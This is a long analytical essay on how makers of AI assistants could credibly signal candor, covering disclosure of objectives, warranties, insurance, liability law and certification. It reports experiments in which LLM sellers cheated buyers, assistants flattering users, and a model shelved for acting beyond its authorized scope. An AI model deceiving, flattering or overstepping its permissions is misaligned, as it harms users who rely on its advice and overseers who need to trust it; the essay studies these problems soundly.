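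Letting outside researchers study a model is harder for a shading maker to copy, because it raises the detection rate. The public can see that a maker has granted access, but often not the terms. A shading maker runs little risk of detection if it chooses the researchers, approves what they publish, or gives them a different version from the one its customers use. The risk is much greater when researchers choose their own tests and need no permission to publish.

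Hu and Lei (2023), in *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets*, modeled how partial checking of this kind affects an expert and his client. The expert posts prices and announces a diagnostic test. With some probability, called his credibility, a monitor forces him to report the result truthfully. Otherwise he can report whatever he likes, and the client never learns which case she is in. A credibility of zero is cheap talk, and a credibility of one is full commitment.

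Suppose one problem in three is serious, the expert earns more on the serious treatment, and the client will buy it only if she is at least 60% sure she needs it. An unmonitored expert always reports a serious problem. If his credibility is one half, a report of a serious problem is true half the time, so she refuses the treatment. Once his credibility reaches two-thirds, the report is true 60% of the time and she accepts it.

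Hu and Lei find that an expert's profit doesn't depend on his credibility until it passes a threshold, and rises with it after that. A maker that opens its model only a little may therefore earn nothing extra. Clients are no better off above the threshold, because the expert raises his prices by as much as they gain from being able to believe him. That result comes from a model with a single seller. In the standard model with liability, competition passed most of the gains to buyers. Still, a regulator who requires monitoring in a concentrated market shouldn't assume that users will be better off.

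### Giving up revenue or a model

An AI maker's choice to sell subscriptions instead of advertising is easy to observe and removes a reason to favor advertisers. But a maker whose AI gives slanted advice can make the same choice and flatter its subscribers to get them to renew.

Refusing commissions on the products an assistant recommends comes closer to meeting Spence's condition. Suppose a candid maker would earn commissions of 2 per user on products it would have recommended anyway, while a maker that steers its users would earn 7. If the premium is 5, refusing commissions is profitable only for the candid maker. But the refusal is hard to observe, since payments between companies are private and a maker may own the product itself.

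Withholding a finished model costs a maker more. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) describes OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Outsiders can see that the release didn't happen, but they have to take the test results on trust. A maker that shades its advice could make the same announcement about a model that was too expensive to run or not good enough to sell.

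If the account is accurate, OpenAI gave up revenue by withholding the model, which is better evidence than a statement of values. But it is evidence about a quality other than candor. The model acted without permission, and a maker might withhold such a model for fear of lawsuits while its other products continue to flatter users. Delaying a popular model because it failed a sycophancy test would signal candor. OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update was weaker evidence of candor because users had already noticed the problem.

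### Removing the reason to shade

A signal helps buyers tell makers apart, whereas a commitment changes what a maker gains by shading its advice. Refusing commissions does both. A maker that earns nothing from steering users has no reason to steer them, whether or not it is honest.

Equal mark-ups, which the standard model requires under verifiability, work the same way. An assistant that also recommends products would match this by earning the same amount whatever it recommends.

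Suppose a founder asks her AI assistant whether she needs accounting software. The assistant's maker earns 12 a month if she takes its own package, 4 if she takes a rival's through a referral, and nothing if she keeps her spreadsheet. The maker could negotiate to earn the same from either package, but nobody will pay it a commission when she keeps her spreadsheet. It can equalise all three only by taking nothing on any of them and charging for the advice itself. In practice this means separating diagnosis from sale, so that the company giving the advice doesn't sell the product or take money from those who do. Bester and Dahm showed in 2018 that separating diagnosis from treatment can, in theory, produce the best possible outcome even when only the customer can judge the result.

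Separating advice from sales removes an adviser's reason to steer customers toward particular products, but the adviser still earns more by flattering them and checking less. For it to earn the same mark-up on a thorough review as on a quick opinion, the difference in price would have to equal the cost of the extra checking (4 on the standard figures). The founder would also need a dependable record of which service she got.

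Equal mark-ups work only if buyers notice them. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1 play both sellers and buyers in the standard market. In single-round markets with verifiability, sellers told to maximize their own payoff posted average prices of 5 and 9, a mark-up of 3 on each service, and no buyer approached them. Sellers with no stated objective posted 4 and 7, which favor undertreatment. Every buyer approached them, and fraud was widespread.

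Over 16 rounds, the AI buyers pushed prices down instead of looking at mark-ups. With verifiability and default sellers, the market was 9% efficient. A founder who sends an AI agent to choose her adviser may therefore get a low price from a seller with an incentive to cheat her. A maker that adopts equal mark-ups would have to explain them, because neither human buyers nor AI agents can be relied on to work them out.

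Regulators could also set prices. Hu and Lei found that when prices are set externally, total welfare is highest when the expert earns the same margin on both treatments and discloses everything. But a lower price can harm the client if it discourages disclosure. A regulator who capped the price of thorough reviews below their cost would give AI makers a reason to have their systems find nothing wrong.

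### Disclosing the objective

Erlei's 2025 study tested another kind of commitment, in which a seller hands its decisions to an AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and buyers learn what the AI is instructed to maximise. The study compared four combinations of people and AI in one-round markets with the standard costs and values.

In the AI–AI markets, Claude played every seller and buyer. Erlei gave the sellers either no objective or one of three: the seller's own payoff, fairness between seller and buyer, or the total payoff of both. Without liability, no buyer approached a seller in any of these four conditions. Prices were too high for buyers who expected to be cheated, and that expectation was correct for sellers with a selfish objective and often for those with none. With liability, every buyer entered the market.

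In the human–human markets, about 65% of buyers approached a seller when sellers were not liable, and about 80% did when sellers were. Only 15% to 20% of sellers overcharged, although they had no reason other than conscience not to. Roughly 30% of sellers planned to cheat at least one of their four buyers.

In the human–AI markets, people bought from AI sellers instructed to maximise the seller's payoff. With no rules, between 44% and 50% of buyers entered, compared with 66% when the sellers were human. Buyers earned less than half as much as in the human market, and sellers earned more.

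One version of the AI seller first received 300 records of human trading, and it copied the human habit of equal mark-ups, charging 4 and 8. Under verifiability, about two-thirds of buyers approached it, as many as approached human sellers. It then gave all of them the cheap service although it had nothing to gain by doing so, contrary to the standard model's assumption that such a seller will be honest.

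In the human–AI–human markets, a large majority of human sellers chose to delegate their prices and treatments to the AI under every rule. Sellers who could also choose the AI's objective were 6 to 9 percentage points more likely to delegate. The most popular objectives were the seller's own payoff and the total payoff, and 20% of these sellers chose fairness. Overall, a small majority picked an objective that took the buyer into account.

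The table shows each market's income as a share of the most it could have produced. In the last four rows, human sellers could delegate to the AI.

| Market | No rules | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI–AI | No trade | No trade | 100% |
| Human–human | 61% | 65% | 84% |
| Human–AI, no trading records | 37% | 39% | 84% |
| Seller chooses objective, buyers see it | 74% | 72% | 94% |
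| Seller chooses objective, buyers don't see it | 52% | 52% | 83% |
| Selfish objective only, buyers see it | 52% | 47% | 85% |
| Selfish objective only, buyers don't see it | 51% | 56% | 91% |

Without liability, disclosing a chosen objective raised efficiency by 20 percentage points or more, and the whole gain disappeared when the objective was concealed. The gain came from buyers choosing different sellers. With no rules and hidden objectives, 53% of buyers went to sellers with a selfish AI, which charged the lowest prices. When buyers could see the objectives, that share fell to 11%, and the share choosing an AI that maximised the total payoff rose from 20% to 58%.

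Whether sellers gained from disclosure depended on the rules. With no rules, they earned the most (1.9 each) when every AI was selfish and buyers didn't know it, and 1.5 when they chose the AI's objective and buyers saw it. Under verifiability, they earned 0.9 when the selfishness was hidden and 1.5 when the choice was open. If the market for AI advice resembles the case with no rules, makers won't disclose voluntarily and a regulator would have to require it.

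Two features of the experiment favored disclosure. The researchers made the disclosures themselves, so every statement the buyers read was true. Erlei notes that without regulation buyers would probably treat such statements as cheap talk, since a selfish seller could just as easily announce a generous objective. Sellers also didn't know that buyers might see their choice, so none of them chose a kind objective to impress buyers. If disclosure were profitable, more sellers would choose a kind objective, and some would look for ways around it.

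### From a prompt to a trained model

In Erlei's experiment, the objective was one sentence in a prompt, and buyers could know exactly what it was. A commercial assistant's behavior comes mostly from its training, and nobody, including the maker, can find its objective by inspecting the trained model. A maker that publishes an objective is stating what it wanted the training to achieve.

Even in the experiment, knowing the sentence that gave an AI seller its goal wasn't enough to predict what it would do. Under liability, sellers maximising the total payoff overcharged 92% of the time, because overcharging doesn't change the total. Under verifiability, sellers told to care only about fairness undertreated half the buyers with big problems, which a buyer who saw the word "fairness" would not have expected.

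The results also depended on the model. When Erlei and Meub gave GPT-5.1 the same objectives, the fairness objective nearly eliminated undertreatment but produced substantial overtreatment. The total-payoff sellers were mostly honest but set their prices so low that they lost money on average over the 16 rounds, which no company could sustain. With no objective at all, GPT-5.1 cheated almost as consistently as it did when told to be selfish. So a maker's assurance that it never told its assistant to put the company first is weak evidence of candor.

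Disclosing an assistant's hidden instructions is still worthwhile, because those instructions alone accounted for the large differences in sycophancy between Naveed and Fain's versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Buyers would need assurance that the published instructions are the ones in use. An auditor could provide it by comparing them with the text the maker's servers send in a random sample of conversations. Buyers would also need tests of the finished product, since the instructions explain only part of its behavior.

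A maker could get closer to disclosing the real objective by publishing what it rewards in training. The assistants that Kirk and colleagues trained on people's ratings became more sycophantic, so it would help a buyer to know how much weight training gives to user approval. An auditor with access to the training records could confirm the disclosure. The disclosure would not settle how the assistant behaves, but it would be a true or false claim about the past, unlike a statement of the assistant's values.

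### A signal that does harm

Signals can also lead capable advisers to give worse advice. Erlei and Meub (2024), in *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets*, studied markets in which three experts competed for three buyers over 25 rounds. One expert diagnosed correctly 75% of the time and the other two 50%, and buyers didn't know which was which. From the eleventh round, any expert could pay 10 coins a round to rent an algorithm that raised diagnostic accuracy to as much as 90%. The fee was added to the buyer's price, and buyers could see who had rented the algorithm.

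In the first round with the algorithm, 84% of the less able experts rented it, compared with 56% of the able ones. Over all 15 rounds, 73% and 45% did. The gap disappeared in a parallel version where experts could pay the same amount to improve their own skill. The able experts apparently declined the algorithm to show that they didn't need it. A second experiment supported this interpretation: the gap came from able experts who believed that buyers would see renting as a sign of low ability. The gap also disappeared when only one round was left and experts had no reputation to protect.

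Declining the aid cost less able experts more than able ones, as Spence's theory requires. If experts set equal mark-ups and follow their diagnoses, a visit to a less able expert is worth 40 coins to the buyer without the aid and about 57 with it. A visit to an able expert is worth about 57 either way, because the better diagnosis from the aid is worth roughly what the fee adds to the price. But the signal wasn't very informative. One expert in three was able, and based on the figures for all 15 rounds, an expert who declined had only about a one in two chance of being able. A visit to an expert who declined was therefore worth about 49 coins on average, so buyers would have done better with one who used the aid.

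In this experiment, the able experts' buyers lost nothing on average when their expert declined the aid, because it was expensive at 10 coins. If it had cost 2 coins, each refusal would have cost them about 8 coins a visit. Since AI tools are often cheap compared with a professional's time, the loss outside the laboratory could easily be larger. The sample was also small, with only 25 able experts offered the algorithm.

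Makers of assistants face a similar temptation, because an assistant that says "I don't know", looks something up, or sends the founder to a lawyer may seem less capable than one that answers at once. If buyers see this behavior as weakness, the maker of a capable assistant has a reason to train the assistant to avoid it, and the founder would then get a confident answer when she needed a lawyer.

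## Warranties on advice

A warranty is a promise to pay if a product fails. The more often the product fails, the more the promise costs the seller, so sellers of reliable products can afford warranties that sellers of unreliable ones can't. A warranty on advice could therefore signal candor, but only if somebody can establish that the advice failed.

### Why a warranty can signal quality

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, described two ways to make a believable promise. A jeweler can state a diamond's weight and agree to take the stone back if an objective party finds that it weighs less. A carmaker can't easily prove that it builds cars well, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, which anyone can observe.

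Buyers can also learn something from a missing warranty. Suppose a machine is worth 100 to its buyer if it works and 20 if it fails. A warranty that pays 80 on failure leaves her with 100 in either case, so she will pay up to 100 without knowing the failure rate. Now suppose a seller offers the machine for 90 with no warranty. He prefers this only if his warranty payments would have averaged more than 10, meaning his machines fail more than 12.5% of the time. The machine is then worth less than 90 to her, so she should refuse it. The same reasoning applies to any other price he might set without a warranty. Grossman concluded that even a monopolist can't mislead buyers who reason this way.

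Grossman contrasted this result with Michael Spence's 1977 model, in which many sellers compete and those with better products offer larger warranties. Buyers in Spence's model must already know how warranties vary with quality in the market, while buyers in Grossman's need only think about the seller's motives.

*Warranties* (Wehrt 1998), a survey of the research that followed, points out that warranties are believable because courts enforce them. A firm that closes before its defects are found pays nothing, which matters when a young company sells advice that may take years to go wrong. The better product must also save more in payouts than it adds in production costs. If a warranty pays 80 per failure, and one seller's machines fail 10% of the time and another's 50%, the warranties cost 8 and 40 on average. The better seller can then undercut the other only if each machine costs less than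 32 extra to build.

Buyers also need a realistic idea of how often the product fails. Wehrt reports Spence's finding that competing sellers offer no warranties if buyers underestimate the failure rate and care only about average outcomes. A buyer who thinks one machine in ten fails would pay 8 for a warranty that pays out 80, but if half of the machines fail, the warranty costs the seller 40 to provide. Users of AI assistants may be in this position, since participants in experiments by Rathje and colleagues rated sycophantic chatbots as unbiased. People who think their assistant never flatters them won't pay extra for compensation in case it does.

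### When the buyer's conduct affects the result

Real warranties usually cover only part of the loss. In *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard*, Cooper and Ross (1985) explained that this is because both the seller and the buyer affect how well a product performs. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the cost. It is double here because neither side can see how much care the other takes in building or using the product.

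Suppose a breakdown costs 100, and the seller and the buyer can each lower the chance of one by 20 percentage points by spending 15. Both should do so, since each step reduces the expected loss by 20. But the seller gains from taking care only if the warranty pays more than 75, and the buyer gains only if it pays less than 25, so no warranty gets both to take care. If care costs 8 instead of 15, any payout between 40 and 60 gives both a reason to take it.

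Cooper and Ross (1988), in *An Intertemporal Model of Warranties*, used the same reasoning to explain why cover usually shrinks over time and ends long before the product wears out. Wehrt adds that cover commonly ends if the owner tries to open the product, and that parts deep inside, which the owner can't affect, are often covered for longer.

Users of advice strongly influence its results. A founder who asks whether to open a second shop chooses which figures to show the assistant, decides whether to follow its advice, and runs the shop. If the assistant's maker promised to cover the losses of failed shops, founders with doubtful plans would be the first to sign up, and some would leave out their debts. A maker can more safely warrant what happens on its own servers, because users can't affect it.

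Having to pay for failures can also make an adviser too cautious. Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues (2023), in *Serving Consumers in an Uncertain World*, modeled a seller who pays a penalty whenever the cheap service fails to solve a serious problem. In their experiment with 576 people, 40% of problems were serious, the penalty was 50, and in one condition diagnoses were right only 70% of the time. At that accuracy, a problem diagnosed as minor still has a 22% chance of being serious, so the cheap service carries an expected penalty of 11. Even if both services earn the same margin, which would otherwise keep sellers honest, one who cares only about money will therefore give everyone the costly service.

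In one version of the experiment, the cheap service earned the seller 40 and the costly one 20. With that gap, the penalty of 50 makes following the diagnosis most profitable. By my arithmetic, any penalty between about 33 and 90 would do the same. Below that range the seller would give everyone the cheap service, and above it the costly one. Consistent with this, sellers provided the right service most often when the cheap one earned more.

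Makers of assistants sold by flat subscription earn more from agreeable answers than from thorough corrections. A moderate penalty for missed flaws could cancel that advantage without causing many needless warnings. Whoever set the penalty would need to know the maker's margins and how accurate its assistant is.

### What a maker can warrant

Grossman's condition is that a third party can check the promise cheaply. His example of a promise that fails is "make the buyer happy". Three kinds of promise about advice can meet the condition.

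The maker of an AI assistant can make promises about how its advice is produced, such as that nobody paid for a recommendation, that the answer came from the advertised model version, and that the assistant opened every source it cites. An auditor can check these promises against payment records and server logs, which users can't inspect. The promises cover only part of candor. They rule out paid steering and false claims to have read a source, but not flattery, since an assistant can read every page of a business plan and still praise it too much.

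**Factual errors.** A maker can promise to pay a fixed sum for each nonexistent citation or misstated tax rate. This promise covers accuracy but may reduce candor, because a maker that pays for false statements and not for vague ones has a reason to train its assistant to be vague. The promise should therefore also commit the assistant to naming its sources and giving figures.

**Calibration.** A maker can promise that events its assistant rates 90% likely will happen at least 85% of the time. This works only over many forecasts. Over 25 forecasts, a perfectly calibrated assistant would fall short of 85% by chance about 24% of the time, while one whose 90% forecasts came true only 80% of the time would meet that threshold about 23% of the time. Over 400 independent forecasts, each of these errors would occur less than 1% of the time. The natural buyer is therefore a bank, a large firm, or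 a group of small customers who pool their forecasts. The buyer should choose the questions, since the maker could otherwise pick easy ones, and should exclude events that users can influence.

No maker can warrant that a single answer is sincere. Suppose the assistant approves a founder's plan for a shop and the shop fails. To award her money for insincerity, an arbitrator would have to decide whether the assistant believed the plan was sound when it answered. He could not determine this from the text of the answer or the failure of the shop. He could put the plan to the same model version 100 times in neutral words. If it found the flaw 80 times, he might suspect that the answer to the founder was insincere, but the assistant might have sincerely missed the flaw, as it did in the other 20 trials.

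A maker can, however, warrant how often its assistant shades its advice. It might promise that changing the author's name will change the verdict in no more than 2% of paired prompts, and pay every subscriber if an independent test finds a higher rate. That wouldn't compensate the founder for her particular loss, but it would make flattery expensive for the maker.

### A worked example

Suppose a maker promises that its assistant has opened every source it cites, and will pay a fixed sum to any user who shows otherwise. Buyers who believe the promise pay $24 more a year, and candor costs the maker $12 a year per user. Each year, a candid maker accidentally breaks the promise for 2% of its users, while a maker that shades breaks it for 20%. Users or auditors detect 30% of the breaches. Another 1% of users win a false claim, for instance with a doctored screenshot.

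A shading maker that copies the warranty pays 20% × 30% + 1% = 7% of its users. Copying loses money if 7% of the payout exceeds the $24 premium, which requires a payout above about $343. At that payout, the candid maker pays 2% × 30% + 1% = 1.6% of its users, or $5.49 per user. It keeps about $18.50 of the premium, which covers the $12 cost of candor.

If only 3% of breaches come to light, the shading maker pays 1.6% of its users, and the payout must rise to $1,500. The candid maker then pays 1.06% of its users, which costs it an average of $15.90 per user across its whole user base. It keeps about $8 of the premium, which doesn't cover the cost of candor, so it would do better to drop both the warranty and the candor.

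| | 30% detected, 1% false claims | 3% detected, 1% false claims | 3% detected, 0.1% false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| True detections per false claim, shading maker | 6 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Smallest payout that deters copying | $343 | $1,500 | $3,429 |
| Candid maker's cost per user | $5.49 | $15.90 | $5.49 |
| Candid maker keeps | $18.51 | $8.10 | $18.51 |
| After the cost of candor | $6.51 | −$3.90 | $6.51 |

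Whether a warranty is possible depends on the ratio of true detections to false claims, not on detection alone. In the last column, detection is as poor as in the middle column, but false claims are ten times rarer, and the candid maker does exactly as well as in the first column. On these figures, a warranty is possible only if a shading maker's users win at least five true claims for every four false ones. If 1% of users win false claims, the detection rate must be at least 6.25%.

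Raising the payout can't make up for a poor ratio, because it raises the candid maker's costs too. It would probably also make the ratio worse, since a payout of $1,500 attracts more doctored screenshots than one of $343.

A maker can improve the ratio by replacing users' claims with random audits. Suppose an auditor checks the logs of a random 3% of users and the maker pays those whose logs show a breach. Users file no claims, so there are no false ones. The payout must be $4,000, but the candid maker pays only $2.40 per user on average and keeps $21.60. Audits work for promises about process, because breaches leave a record on the maker's servers, as long as the maker can't alter the logs. They work much less well for flattery, which an auditor can't see in a single log.

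### What companies and insurers offer

The warranties that AI companies advertise most are copyright indemnities. In 2023, Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers of its Copilot assistants against copyright claims over the output and to pay any judgment, provided the customers had left its content filters on. Google and OpenAI made similar promises to business customers that year. These promises meet Grossman's condition because a court decides whether the output infringes, and the filter requirement deals with the customer's moral hazard. They cover only infringement, so a customer who received worthless advice that infringed no copyright would have no claim under them.

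Refunds for bad advice are rarer, and the best-known one came from a consulting firm. In 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to return the final instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000 after a university researcher noticed invented references in its report for a government department. The report also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte's corrected version disclosed that it had used a GPT-4o model. The refund was for errors that anyone could confirm with a library catalogue, but they came to light because the researcher happened to know the literature. The department said that the report's substance and recommendations were unchanged, and the refund was not based on any claim that they were slanted.

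Makers' standard terms mostly limit their liability instead of offering a warranty. In 2025 OpenAI's terms for individual users in the United States told them not to rely on output as a sole source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. The terms also limited the company's liability to the greater of $100 and the amount the user had paid over the previous 12 months. For someone paying $20 a month, the limit was $240, which is less than the $343 needed to deter a maker from shading its advice in the worked example. A maker that wants buyers to believe its warranty has to exempt the warranty from such limits. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan also leaves its client to bear the losses from its AI agent.

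Insurers sell cover for AI errors. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, covers errors by AI models for up to $50 million. Two start-ups with ties to the Lloyd's of London insurance market, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, specialize in AI risks. Another start-up, Armilla, launched a policy through Lloyd's in 2025 that covers losses when a model performs worse than the insurer expected after testing it. Such cover concerns accuracy. Armilla's policy would not cover losses from an assistant's flattery if the assistant had flattered users as much when the insurer tested it.

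Insurance limits are small compared with the possible losses. Testudo's chief executive said that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. Still, according to Hindustan Times, even a small policy shows that an outside party has assessed a risk and will bear some of it, and insurers often test the model before setting terms.

Other insurers are withdrawing. According to the broker Aon, more than 90% of the AI risks that insurers cover are "silent", meaning that ordinary policies neither mention nor exclude them. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for the American market, published optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes one that removes cover for injury and property damage arising from generative AI. The insurer Berkley introduced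 a broader, "absolute" exclusion for any claim arising from anyone's use of AI. Hamilton Select excludes generative AI from professional liability cover, the policy a consultant or lawyer would claim on after giving bad advice with an assistant's help. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, objected that exclusions would increase uncertainty and disputes, and said it would advise clients to go elsewhere.

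Insurers that add AI cover to cyber policies often cap it. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) gives the example of a firm with $5 million of cyber cover but only $500,000 for an AI claim. It also quotes an Aon executive as saying the industry can absorb a single loss of $400 million but not 10,000 related claims from one provider's error.

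Shading is likely to produce that kind of loss, because one update changes the answers every user gets. Suppose the candid maker in the worked example has 100,000 subscribers, and its accidental breaches affect all of them in one year out of fifty instead of 2% of them every year. Its average cost is unchanged, but in the bad year it owes $343 each to 31% of its subscribers. That comes to about $10.6 million, while the premium brings in $2.4 million a year. Few start-ups could offer this warranty without insurance.

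Insurance can also stop a warranty from signaling candor. Grossman thought it important that sellers provide the cover themselves, so that its terms vary with their quality, unless insurers know each seller's quality and charge accordingly. Suppose an insurer can't tell the two makers in the worked example apart and charges both the average cost of their claims, $14.74 per user. Each maker then keeps $9.26 per user from offering the warranty, so the shading maker gains by copying it, and the candid maker keeps less than candor costs. A buyer who hears that an insurer backs an assistant should therefore ask whether the premium depended on tests for shading.

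Insurers can punish some false statements. In an interview with Help Net Security, *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), the insurance lawyer David Halbreich explains that a company's statements to its insurer about how it controls its AI can become warranties, which the insurer may then use to refuse a claim. This gives a maker a reason to describe its controls accurately, but if the insurer refuses to pay and the maker can't, the injured user goes uncompensated. Halbreich also notes that policies for professional errors usually cover claims made during the policy period, whenever the error occurred, so someone who discovers after several years that her assistant misled her may find that the policy has ended.

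### What the law adds

A company that offers no warranty on its advice can still be liable for it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded him about C$650 in damages.

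The case shows that the law can provide a remedy for bad advice even when the only loss is financial. But it was an easy case because Moffatt had a screenshot and the airline's own website showed that the answer was wrong. Someone who complained of flattery would have neither advantage. The decision also concerned a company's statements about its own fares, and a small-claims tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts.

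The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the directive treats software, including cloud software, as a product and providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Liability is strict, so a claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. These disclosure rules could raise the detection rate for shading, since the maker holds most of the evidence.

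The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that injury now expressly includes medically recognised psychological harm, which could matter to someone whose assistant encouraged a delusion. Only natural persons can claim, so a company that lost money on bad advice can't. A founder who lost her own savings on a second shop can't either, because her loss is purely financial.

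Even an injured user may have trouble claiming under the directive, which doesn't count information as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its column had wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A maker could argue that its assistant's answers are also only information. The user could reply that the defect lies in the software that produced them, which the directive does cover. That reply seems stronger than the maker's argument where the assistant systematically flatters users, but courts have yet to settle the question.

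National law will fill some of the gap. Italy's Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September 2026, gives people harmed by AI systems a right to evidence and a rebuttable presumption that the system caused the harm. According to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*, they can also claim directly from the company's liability insurer. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to ease claims based on fault, but later withdrew it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament are divided over reviving it. In Britain, the Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on whether to treat software and AI as products.

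Suppose the assistant tells the founder that her second shop is a good idea, although it would have pointed out a fatal flaw to a stranger, and she loses $50,000.

| Arrangement | What it covers | What the founder could get |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright indemnity | Infringement | Nothing |
| Insurance for model errors | Accuracy | Nothing directly, since it protects the company that holds the policy |
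| Refund like Deloitte's | Accuracy | Some of her fee, if she finds an error that others can confirm |
| Claim like Moffatt's | Accuracy | Her loss, if she proves a careless false statement and the terms allow it |
| EU directive | Injury, property and personal data | Nothing |
| Warranty on process facts | Part of candor | A fixed sum, if an auditor finds a paid placement or an unread source |

The founder might do better to sue over what the maker knew, because a court can read a company's emails and test results, while nobody can prove what an assistant took to be true. If those records showed that the maker had measured the flattery, released the assistant anyway and advertised it as honest, she could argue that the maker had deceived her. She would still have to show that the advertising led her to rely on the advice. This kind of liability may discourage false claims of candor without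 encouraging candor itself, since a maker that publishes no claims about candor faces less risk of such a suit.

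## Certification: who tests, who pays and what a label does

A user who can't judge an assistant's candor herself can rely on a certifier, an outside body that tests products and publishes a verdict, often as a label. She then has to trust the certifier instead of the assistant, which helps only if the certifier has good reasons to be honest. Those reasons depend on what the certifier tests, who pays it, how often it retests and how much of the result it publishes.

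### What the certificate covers

A certifier can test a model, a finished product or the way a company works. A model is the easiest to test because it is a fixed set of numbers, which lets another tester with access repeat the work. But people use products built on models, and a certificate for GPT-5.4-mini would have applied equally to all four of Naveed and Fain's versions, from accuracy-first to strongly sycophantic.

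A product certificate covers what the founder uses. It has to specify the hidden instructions, search tools and memory settings as well as the model, and it goes out of date whenever the maker changes one of them. A bank that builds its own assistant on a certified product would need a separate certificate, because it adds its own instructions.

A process certificate covers a maker's procedures, such as whether it tests for sycophancy before each release and who can stop a release. Procedures change more slowly than models, so a process certificate stays valid longer than a product certificate. But if the procedures set no limit on shading, a maker can follow them and still release an assistant that flatters users. For candor, a buyer should probably ask for a product certificate first, and treat a process certificate as evidence that the maker will have the product tested again when it changes.

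### Who pays for the test

Makers are the obvious ones to pay for certification because they profit from the label. Credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, show what can go wrong. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, studied Standard & Poor's, which charged investors for its ratings until 1974 and then began charging bond issuers. Moody's had already made that switch, so its ratings of the same bonds served as a benchmark.

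While S&P charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P switched to charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. It raised ratings only for bonds that posed a greater conflict of interest, meaning those with higher expected fees or lower credit quality. The comparison shows that ratings depended partly on who paid for them, but not which agency's ratings were more accurate.

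*Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) studies loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's rating falls. Rating agencies were slower and less likely to downgrade these borrowers when a downgrade would raise their costs, especially if the borrower was one of the agency's most profitable clients. Legal settlements between the major agencies and the US government did not stop this. The banks that made the loans priced in the conflict of interest, but the investors who later bought the loans did so less. Similarly, a large company with its own testers could discount a generous certificate for an AI assistant, while most individual users would trust it.

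A handful of makers supply most AI assistants, so a certifier could easily come to depend on one of them. The certifier would then be most tempted to be lenient with the products that have the most users.

Sellers who pay for ratings can also shop for the best one. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that there is ample evidence that they do, and that agencies inflate ratings to win business. Shopping can mislead buyers even if every certifier is honest. Suppose an assistant shades its advice often enough to fail an honest test 70% of the time. A maker that tries three certifiers and publishes only the best result will pass about 66% of the time. As with a maker's own tests, the remedy is to register each test in advance and publish every result.

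Lucas also argues that ending payment by issuers would not by itself make ratings accurate. A certifier that gains nothing by flattering its clients may also have little reason to work carefully. Charging the certificate's users would give the certifier a reason to be useful to them, but a test result that one bank pays for can soon reach other banks that paid nothing.

### A field experiment in Gujarat

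The best evidence on how to keep certifiers honest comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court introduced a scheme in which highly polluting plants hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Audit firms could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar firms that filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

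In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to it for two years.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
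| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Unannounced second measurement of 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

Engineering colleges carried out the second measurements, called backchecks, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. The colleges also measured pollution at a sample of plants under the usual system, where 29% of audit readings falsely showed the plant to be within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants reduced it most.

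In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The gap remained in a comparison of each firm's reports under the two systems, so the result doesn't depend on the new system attracting more honest auditors. Buyers may not learn much from a reputable name on a certificate if the certifier's income depends on its verdicts.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, their experiment could not measure each one's effect. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without backchecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and also take a bribe. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. Random assignment would not be enough if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

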